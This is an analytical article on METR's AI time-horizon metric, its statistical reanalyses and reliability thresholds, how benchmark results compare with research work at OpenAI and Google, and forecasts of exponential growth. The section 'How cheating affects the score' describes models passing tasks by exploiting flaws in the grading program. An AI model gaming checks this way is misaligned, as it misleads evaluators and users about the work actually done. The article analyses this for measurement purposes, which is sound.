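The estimates also depend on whether METR's formula converts human time into difficulty correctly. The success curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount every time its human time doubles. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* suspected that the reasoning is circular, because METR takes the logarithm of task length as the natural scale for ability and then finds that ability on that scale grows in a straight line.

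Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, test this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis. Their fuller model uses item-response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. It then relates difficulty to the time humans take, using a curve that can have any shape as long as difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. The model also accounts for how related tasks tend to be easy or hard together.

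Their curve is nearly straight except for a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. This partly answers the charge of circularity, because the logarithmic scale fits most of the range even though the curve could have taken another shape.

Fithian and Nguyen checked whether the more flexible curve was just fitting noise by testing it on tasks that had not been used to fit it. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results on each group after fitting each model to the other four. The flexible curve did better than METR's approach on all twelve combinations of four accuracy measures and three ways of weighting the tasks.

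Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the models of the GPT-4 era. Some of their corrected horizons lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis hardly changes the values forecasters now start from.

Fithian and Nguyen say they do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart. Their statistical models, like METR's, estimate a system's ability without using its release date. The exponential trend appears only when someone plots those estimates against time, so the curve-fitting can't have produced it.

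When they plotted each system's estimated ability, rescaled but not converted to minutes, the points matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's method seems to capture general ability on the suite very well, but the conversion of that ability into human time is less certain, so the line may represent something slightly different from a time horizon.

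Forecasters depend on that conversion when they extend the trend to a work month or a work year. The tasks Fithian and Nguyen studied take people up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If the curve has another flat stretch between a day and a month, horizons will grow quickly there even if models improve little. Horizons will grow more slowly if the curve gets steeper, even if models improve as fast as before. METR's usual formula assumes a straight line and would not show either change, so longer suites such as TH2 need their own check of how human time relates to difficulty.

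### Success half the time

Much of the public argument is about the 50% threshold rather than the human times. When METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at at least 16 hours in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that generative AI's main problem is unreliability, which a graph of 50% success doesn't address. He also rejected the worry that Mythos had "broken" the chart by completing nearly everything in the suite, writing that there was plenty of room left to measure improvement at an 80% success threshold and even more at 95%.

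The 50% horizon does not show whether a model is reliable enough to use. METR chose 50% because it is the easiest level to estimate. The effect of this choice on forecasts depends on the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. If that ratio is constant, requiring 80% reliability delays every forecast date by the same amount and does not change the doubling time.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model that predicts this ratio. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time, and that one failure ruins the whole attempt. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element, and the 50% time horizon h is the agent's half-life:

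probability of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which explains why a model with a one-day horizon can't simply do two days' work by repeating itself. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322h

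Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every AI system. The model has one adjustable number per system, while METR's curve has two, yet Ord judged that his model fitted the original data about as well. He presented it as a rough regularity that still needed a formal statistical test.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had an 80% horizon a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Later models are further off. The table uses METR's TH1 results, including the values for o3 and GPT-5 that tdko collected and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5.

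| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR | METR's 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 25% |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 9% |

For Opus 4.5, the model predicts an 80% horizon more than three times as long as METR's. The gap has widened with each model in the table. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon less than doubled. Taken at face value, these figures mean that models improved quickly on long tasks in 2025 but became reliable much more slowly, as Marcus would expect.

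One possible reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. Ord noted that each task might have its own failure rate, in which case success across the suite would fall quickly at first, as the model fails the hard tasks, and then slowly. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest 16 hours. The 50% horizon for the mixture is about three hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 22% instead of the 32% that a single half-life would give.

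Fithian and Nguyen found strong evidence of such differences. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by METR's curve, a model's repeated runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but they did so in 83%. Running a model several times will therefore do less to improve on a 50% success rate than it would if runs were independent, since a second attempt will usually end like the first.

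Ord noticed that people's results also depart from a constant failure rate. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they should have succeeded on only about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better than AI agents at recovering from mistakes. But the data also combine people of different ability, and Ord points out that this alone could produce the pattern.

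The low 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 may also result from METR's formula. Kwa warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because METR fits only two numbers to each model, the 50% horizon and the slope. If a new model does better than the last on very long tasks and equally well on short ones, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter and crosses 80% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon can therefore fall even though the model has not become worse at anything. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for high success rates, but METR had too few tasks to fit one.

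In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry tried a simpler alternative in which all models share one slope. Fithian and Nguyen confirmed that this version predicts unseen tasks better than METR's standard method on nearly every measure. With a shared slope, the ratio of the 80% to the 50% horizon is the same for every model by construction, so the decline in the table would disappear. The decline is therefore weak evidence that reliability is falling behind, though the true ratio may not be constant. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months, close to the recent pace at 50%, which further weakens that evidence.

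The level of the 80% horizon is less certain than its growth. Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) is a Bayesian reanalysis that mainly compares growth curves, but Moss also says in the title that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. A forecaster who requires 80% success rather than 50% has to wait 1.6 doublings longer if Ord's ratio holds, and 3.4 longer at Opus 4.5's ratio. At four months per doubling, these delays are about seven and fourteen months.

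At still higher success rates, estimates depend almost entirely on the formula used. Ord's model gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve, extended from Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, gives about seven seconds. METR's suite can't show which estimate is more accurate. Kwa points out that if faults in a benchmark kept every model's score at or below 98%, METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for all of them, however reliable they were. Marcus is right that Mythos had room to improve at 95%, but METR's suite could not have measured the improvement reliably.

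### How cheating affects the score

A model can get a passing score without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks its answer. Evaluators can count such a run as a failure, count it as a pass or leave it out, and the choice can change the estimated time horizon considerably.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in four and cheats in two. The table shows its horizon under each treatment, assuming that its success curve is about as flat as Opus 4.5's (β = 0.4) and that cheating has the same effect on the log-odds at every task length.

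| Treatment of cheating | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 4 of 10, or 40% | 8 hours |
| Leave the run out | 4 of 8, or 50% | 16 hours |
| Count it as success | 6 of 10, or 60% | 32 hours |

The same ten attempts give horizons that differ by a factor of four, which is eight months of progress if horizons double every four months. With a steeper curve, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the range would narrow to about 11 to 24 hours.

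The treatments also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure gives the length of task that the model completes as instructed, which is what an employer would want to know. It may understate what the model could do, because the model might have been able to complete some of the tasks on which it cheated. Leaving the runs out means assuming that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, although it may have cheated because they were too hard. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model satisfies the scoring program, which can overstate its ability to do the work.

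More tasks would not settle how best to score runs in which a model cheats. The choice would hardly affect the doubling time if all models cheated equally often, because it would shift their horizons by similar amounts. But if newer models cheat more often, forecasters who count cheating as success will get a shorter doubling time from the same runs than those who count it as failure.

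## Does the trend hold for work outside the benchmark?

METR built its trend line from tasks with clear instructions and a program to check the result. Forecasters apply the line to AI research, much of which has neither. A constant gap between time horizons on the two kinds of work would delay the forecast dates by a fixed number of months, while a widening gap would delay distant goals most. On AI companies' own work, time horizons seem to be 15 to 40 times shorter than on the benchmark, but it is much less clear whether the gap is growing.

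### What METR's tasks leave out

Kwa and colleagues disclosed how their tasks differ from real ones, as Witkin acknowledges in his critique of the chart. Because software scores every task, the tasks can't be very open-ended or depend much on value judgments. The AI never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it needs no prior knowledge of a project. Few tasks require it to economize on a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Lee adds that real workplace tasks are usually tied to others, that the goal may change during the work, and that people may disagree afterward about whether the result is any good.

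These omissions make the horizon too long only if they hide difficulties that hurt AI more than people, because the horizon compares the two. Unclear goals and difficult colleagues slow people down too. But if a programmer spends an afternoon clarifying a vague request by email, while an AI agent given the same request builds the wrong thing, the AI's horizon on vague requests is shorter than its horizon on METR's tasks.

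*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a reason to expect AI to do worse on work outside the benchmark than on the benchmark itself. An evaluator can write an automatic check only for a problem whose solution is easy to recognize, and an AI company can train a model against the same kind of check. AI should therefore be unusually good at whatever is easy to put in a benchmark. Thomas Kwa of METR accepts much of this. He says that anything a program can grade can become a training exercise, and that METR would find it hard to build more realistic exercises than the AI companies do, which it would need to do to avoid overstating real performance.

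The essay also questions whether time is a sensible measure of difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. One commenter answered that METR had found an empirical regularity, which can be useful without a theory behind it. AI developers likewise rely on the observed relation between the size of a training run and a model's prediction error. This is a fair defense for the tasks METR has measured, but the trend would have to be checked separately for other work.

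### Messier tasks in the original study

Kwa and colleagues made a first check in 2025 by rating the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as irreversible mistakes, surroundings that change by themselves, and instructions that don't explain how the result will be judged. A task got one point for each feature. Models did worse on messy tasks than their length would predict, and success fell by about eight percentage points for each extra point. But models had improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

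Even METR's messiest tasks are quite tidy, so forecasters can't assume that pattern holds for all work and correct for messiness by subtracting a few doublings. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. The authors thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A paper that scored 12 would be almost nine points above the average task. If each point lowered the success rate by eight percentage points, that difference would reduce any success rate below about 70% to zero. The relation can't stay linear over that range, so we can't infer much from the result about how well AI would do at research, or how fast it is improving there.

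Commenters on the LessWrong essay disagreed about how reassuring the similar trends were. One thought they were enough to settle the concern about the growth rate, but not the one about the current level. Another called them very weak evidence on either point because the suite had no very messy tasks.

### Mathematics, computer screens and freelance jobs

Later in 2025, Kwa and his colleague Vincent Cheng applied the time-horizon method to nine benchmarks from other fields. They usually had to estimate how long the tasks took people, and often had only a model's total score instead of its result on each task, so their horizon estimates are rougher than those in METR's main series.

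Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. In visual computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and moving a cursor, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling. But visual horizons were growing at a similar pace to those in software. The horizon for self-driving cars grew far more slowly, doubling less than once a year. In January 2026 Kwa estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for a physical task, making coffee, at about two minutes, compared with one to two hours or more for similar models on METR's main chart.

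A commenter on the LessWrong essay took this comparison as some evidence that horizons double every few months in many fields, and some evidence against applying one field's horizon to another. The commenter thought METR's number gave approximately no information about AI's current ability to do things such as invent new science. On this reading, forecasters have more reason to apply METR's doubling time to other fields than its horizon lengths, although the self-driving result shows that even the doubling time doesn't hold in every field.

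Hacking is one field where the growth seems at least as fast. The UK AI Security Institute keeps a separate series for cyberattack tasks, and in May 2026 it reported that the newest results were above the earlier trend. The institute's 4.2-month doubling time is for METR's 80% horizon, so it isn't independent evidence from another field. The cyberattack series extends the trend only to work similar to programming, not to messy work, because evaluators can usually check mechanically whether an attack worked.

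In some fields, task length hardly predicts success. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark made from paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Kwa wrote that he still didn't know why. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that the time a person needs for an economically relevant task was a poor predictor of AI success on it. Fithian and Nguyen cite this work among the critiques of time horizons outside software.

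A weak link between task length and success is more damaging than a short horizon would be. Suppose a model's success rate at some task length rises from 45% to 55%. On METR's success curve with a slope (β) of 0.7, which is typical of its software tasks, the 50% horizon becomes 1.5 times as long. If length barely matters and the slope is only 0.1, the same modest gain makes the horizon 16 times as long, which is four doublings. A chart of horizons would then mostly show noise, so the success rate itself is a better measure of progress on such work. Fithian and Nguyen's reanalysis showed that this problem is largely absent from METR's own tasks.

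### What agents do at OpenAI and Google

Until September 2026, nobody outside the AI companies knew how often agents succeeded at the companies' own research tasks. That month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave success rates by task length for January to July. An update on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, extended the series to October and counted the tasks that agents completed on their own.

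| OpenAI's estimate of human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but far below what METR's chart would suggest. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should succeed at well over half of all tasks that take people two to four hours.

Success also varies widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The overall success rate therefore depends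 heavily on which tasks people give the agents.

OpenAI warns that this mix may have changed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the progress. Or they may have learned which tasks agents tend to get wrong and stopped delegating those, which would exaggerate the progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but nobody needed those tasks done.

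A company can also benefit from agents that often fail. In the same OpenAI report, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that in the September data, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. METR's tests allow no intervention, so they don't measure how much an agent achieves with an occasional correction.

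Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers a single period, so it shows a level but no growth rate.

### How wide is the gap?

Ramez Naam uses these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the well-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and 9 minutes for Google's. He writes that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times as long for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours, and 41 times as long for Google, or roughly six hours. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

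The longer number in each comparison is Naam's estimate, not a METR measurement. For models newer than those on METR's chart, he estimates horizons using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The longest 80% horizon on the chart he shows is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That would be 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although this compares October's agents with a model from the spring. Naam also raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools, and without that correction the gap would be wider.

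The choice of 80% matters more. METR's 80% horizons are much less certain than its 50% ones, and most forecasts start from the 50% horizon. A horizon at each level can be estimated roughly from OpenAI's success rates by taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, then drawing the kind of success curve METR uses through the two rates for each month.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
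|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The 80% figure for October matches Naam's partly by luck, since he also corrected for faulty tasks. At 50%, the gap is clearly smaller. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks was about a work week in September. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to make a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models. Dividing these estimates by 2.2 hours gives a gap of 14 to 18 times, about half of what Naam found at 80%.

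Missing context alone may explain a gap of that size. METR measures tasks by how long they take a newcomer, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff on the same work. OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to people who know the project. If so, a two-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's test-takers 10 to 36 hours, the top of which is close to Astra's 40. The agents could then be about as capable as the chart suggests, with much of the gap arising because the two organizations measure tasks by different people's hours. That would still be a problem for a forecast that treats METR's hours as an OpenAI researcher's hours, because the company would be replacing people who know their projects.

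Some real work is no harder for AI than the benchmark. Cotra points out that METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Outside the suite, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to another platform, projects that would each take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws, but they were better than a naive reading of the models' horizons would have suggested. But these projects all had very exact specifications. An agent writing a compiler can test its work against thousands of existing programs, whereas an agent at OpenAI may have to guess what a colleague meant.

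### Is the gap growing?

If the gap stays constant, it only delays the forecast by a fixed time. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, and a factor of 18 is a little over four doublings, or about 17 months. Naam himself notes that exponential growth makes up even a hundredfold difference in seven doublings. His more serious claim is that the gap widens every month. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

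The table above seems to support him, with a doubling time of 18 months at 80% success. At that pace, AI would not do month-long research tasks with 80% reliability until about 2041. But the estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had completed 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and the doubling time would be six months instead of 18. A slightly worse result on long tasks would have made the agents look much more reliable on short ones. Kwa warned of the same effect in METR's own 80% horizons.

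Naam had monthly data and shorter tasks, so his estimate has a firmer basis than two success rates per month. But a few months of data from one company, where the staff choose the tasks, can't establish a long-run growth rate. His evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that real work automatically follows the benchmark, but not to replace METR's doubling time with a much longer one.

The results are less dramatic at 50% success. Research horizons at OpenAI doubled about every five months, compared with METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months for the benchmark, so the ratio of the benchmark horizon to the research horizon grew by nearly half between March and October. The next table starts from the October 2026 research horizon of 2.2 hours and shows when AI would complete half of research tasks that take a month (167 hours).

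| Doubling time on OpenAI's tasks | Month-long research tasks at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months, as on METR's newest suite | late summer 2028 |
| 5 months, as from March to October 2026 | spring 2029 |
| 7 months, as in METR's original trend | mid-2030 |

On METR's own tasks, the same milestone is projected for spring 2027. Most of the delay in the first two rows comes from the present gap. The slower growth rate adds about nine months in the second row, and would add more for a later milestone, such as tasks that take a year.

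### Tasks that need judgment

OpenAI's tasks are real, but most are parts of a larger project that a person has planned. To automate AI research, models would also have to decide what is worth doing and recognize whether it has been done well. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's evaluation of November 2026.

Models from the generation whose time horizon on programming tasks had reached a work week fell short on other kinds of work. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

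OpenAI's data point the same way, if less starkly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents successfully answered 72% of technical questions but succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments to train or evaluate models. Infobae adds that researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every main idea they named in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. This had begun to change in pre-training, where some researchers said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and one credited it with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

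The weakness probably comes from how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can immediately check whether an answer is right, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized claims about AI, was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks and welcomed METR's attempt to test them.

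METR's result shows that models have a weakness, but not how long it will last. When none of the models' evaluations is useful, there is no success rate to extrapolate, and the first useful one might come in three months or in five years. METR had the same problem with GPT-2 on its longer tasks and solved it by adding easier ones. Measuring a trend for judgment would likewise require judgment tasks easy enough for today's models to get partly right.

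METR has also tested AI models on a research task where results are easy to measure but good ideas are hard to find. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and between May 2024 and the spring of 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and up to $10,000 per run to improve it further, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People had needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1%.

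METR used these figures to calculate what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more. The six models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, enough to pay for about 22 hours of a researcher's time at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. Newer models did better than older ones, which is encouraging for those who expect AI to contribute to research soon. But METR calls the human costs very uncertain, and the project's maintainer found many of the AI's ideas not very original, though he thought about 70% of them could in principle go into the project.

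The distinction between checkable work and judgment also affects evidence that doesn't use time horizons. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled relies on an index of easily verified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks this index may overstate the real improvement.

### Programmers with and without AI

From February to June 2025, METR directly tested whether AI helps with real work by studying 16 experienced open-source developers on projects they already knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. The developers took about 20% longer on tasks where they could use AI.

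AI slowed down the developers in this study, even though the best models of the time had a horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark. The developers knew their projects well and had high standards, so they lost time explaining the projects to the AI and repairing what it wrote. The result is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code, where an assistant has more to offer. But it shows that a model can succeed half the time on benchmark programming tasks that take a person an hour and still slow down a good programmer.

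In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with more developers and newer tools. That experiment produced the speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times that the AI Futures Project considered. In a February update, METR (2026) called the data an unreliable guide to AI's current effect, and probably an underestimate, because more and more developers refused to work without AI.

Between the two experiments, the time horizon of the best models grew about fivefold, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. Developers using AI went from about 0.8 times their normal speed to somewhere above 1.04 times. Even if the true speedup was well above METR's estimates, it grew much less than the horizon. The two results are compatible because people still spend time instructing the AI and checking its work.

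The developers' refusal to give up AI is a sign that they find it useful, but their impressions are a poor measure of how much time it saves. In the first experiment, developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

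## Will the growth stay exponential?

Even on METR's own tasks, the time horizon may not keep doubling at a constant pace. If growth is exponential, each doubling takes as long as the one before. If growth is superexponential, each takes less time, and if growth slows, each takes more. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours and assumes that the first doubling takes four months. Each later doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before on the faster path, and 10% more on the slower path.

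| Horizon to reach | Doublings from 40 hours | Superexponential | Steady | Slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work month | 2.1 | 7.8 months | 8.2 months | 8.7 months |
| One work year | 5.6 | 18 months | 23 months | 28 months |
| Ten work years | 9 | 24 months | 36 months | 54 months |
| 160 work years | 13 | 30 months | 52 months | 98 months |

All three paths reach a one-month horizon within four weeks of each other. METR's interval for a single model can span more than three doublings, so its next few measurements probably won't show which path AI is on. The difference matters most to forecasters who require a horizon of many years, because the fastest path reaches a 160-year horizon more than five years before the slowest.

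### The case for superexponential growth

When METR published its trend in March 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo asked people to imagine an AI that almost never fails at tasks that take a professional ten years. If the horizon doubled every six months, AI would take another two years, or four doublings, to reach tasks that take 160 years. Kokotajlo thought it absurd that the first AI would be unable to do those tasks. He argued that AI must at some point jump to doing tasks of any length as well as professionals do, which would make its horizon infinite.

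He also gave a reason for growth to speed up before that point. If an AI can only do tasks up to a certain length, it must lack some skill that longer tasks require. A ten-day project probably requires few skills that a one-day project doesn't, but an hour-long task may require many that a six-minute task doesn't. If AI acquires the missing skills at a constant rate, each doubling should come sooner than the last. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly argues that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months.

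Kokotajlo's argument depends on how skills such as error correction improve. Suppose an agent makes one serious mistake for every hour of human time in a task and repairs 90% of them. If any unrepaired mistake ruins the attempt, Toby Ord's half-life model gives a 50% horizon of about seven hours. Repairing 95% doubles the horizon to 14 hours, and repairing every mistake makes it infinite. If the repair rate rises from 90% by five percentage points a year, the horizon becomes infinite after two years. But if the share of unrepaired mistakes halves every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the horizon doubles every year and never becomes infinite. Kokotajlo's argument requires improvement closer to the first pattern. One person who replied to him doubted that AI would learn the later skills as quickly as the earlier ones, because training data for very long tasks is much scarcer.

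Others questioned whether a horizon measured in human time has to become infinite. Kokotajlo conceded that it depends on the definition. If the horizon is the longest task at which AI matches professionals, an AI that beats them at everything has an infinite horizon. If it only measures which tasks AI can complete, as METR's does, it could keep growing smoothly for a billion years.

METR also counts only successful human attempts when it sets a task's length, so the length of a very long task can understate its difficulty. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many excellent mathematicians had tried and failed. An AI that succeeded at half of such "seven-year tasks" might already be better than any person. If so, AI could reach AGI at some large but finite horizon, even if growth stayed exponential.

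The trend could bend because of its unit of measurement. If chess programs had been measured by how long a grandmaster must think per move to beat them, that number would have risen steadily and then jumped to infinity soon after IBM's Deep Blue, without a matching jump in how well the programs played. Human time may likewise stop being a useful measure of AI once AI overtakes people.

### When would the bend begin?

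Kokotajlo's argument does not establish when growth would speed up. The horizon could double every four months until AI can do ten-year tasks, about three years after September 2026, and only then become infinite. That would be consistent with the argument, but a forecaster who requires a one-year horizon would get the same date as from a steady exponential.

A separate assumption is that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. As titotal pointed out, this would fit infinitely many doublings into ten times the length of the first. The total would be twenty times that length with a 5% reduction and five times with a 20% reduction, and nobody has measured the actual percentage.

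| Reduction per doubling | Time to an infinite horizon, first doubling 4 months | First doubling 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 months | 140 months |
| 10% | 40 months | 70 months |
| 20% | 20 months | 35 months |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, counting from September 2026, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2030 with a first doubling of four months, and in mid-2032 with a first doubling of seven. Most of the growth comes at the end. On the four-month path, a 40-hour horizon grows to about two work years after 20 months, 180 work years after 30 and 17,000 after 35.

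The claim that growth must become faster than exponential can be a reason to expect AGI later. One person who replied to Kokotajlo distinguished two versions of the claim. In the first, a known cause, such as AI doing more of the research, will speed up AI development, which is a reason to expect AGI sooner. In the second, AGI requires an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches, so growth must speed up for AGI to arrive. The second version adds a requirement for AGI, so a forecaster who had thought a finite horizon was enough should expect AGI later.

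### What the measurements show

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from results on METR's TH1.1 suite, including results for GPT-5.2. Moss then fitted four curves to ability over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic curve means superexponential growth. A power law allows growth faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

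All four fitted about equally well. Moss scored them on how well each would predict a result left out of the fit, and the scores differed by only about six points. But their forecasts differed widely. The table shows the average date each one predicts for reaching two time horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets. Moss uses a horizon of 125 years as a possible requirement for the AI Futures Project's automated coder.

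| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, as Kokotajlo's does. The estimate of that date hardly moved from what Moss had assumed beforehand, which means the data contained almost no information about it. The power law bent upward, and Moss concluded that under this model the data do not support slowing growth. But the saturating curve fits equally well, because it looks much like a straight line until it nears its ceiling.

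Moss considers even these intervals too narrow, because they treat the human times as exactly known. Later measurements have also exceeded the forecasts. Counting back from September 2028 at Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months puts the steady exponential at 40 hours in about December 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached about that horizon in September 2026, 15 months earlier. Growth may have sped up, but METR measured Astra on a different suite, and Moss converts ability into hours differently from METR. Much of the gap could exist because one method gives longer horizons than the other for the same ability.

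Data from older models helps a little. A METR researcher replied to Moss that METR has data back to GPT-2, and guessed that a steady exponential or a slightly faster power law would fit the full range best. When Moss added the earlier models, the curves still fitted about equally well, but the data had a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed closely.

Epoch AI made a similar comparison of candidate curves and found an acceleration in METR's 50% horizon and other metrics. Reasoning models seem to be the cause. This is evidence that growth became faster, but not that it will keep getting faster, since a single new training method could have moved AI from one steady exponential to a steeper one. Some of the acceleration may also come from the flat stretch in task difficulty that Fithian and Nguyen found between 2 and 30 minutes.

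### Moss's dispute with METR over 80% success

Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long depends on how one treats tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can be defined as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on tasks of that length picked at random. The second horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the success rate more than very easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figure is 15 minutes, while Moss got 21 minutes by the first definition and less than one minute by the second.

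METR's researchers replied that their method is closer to the second definition, since they fit each success curve to all the tasks, hard and easy. They put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 42 minutes, while Moss's two figures were about 110 and 5 minutes. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR measures success on tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that its method uses the second definition either.

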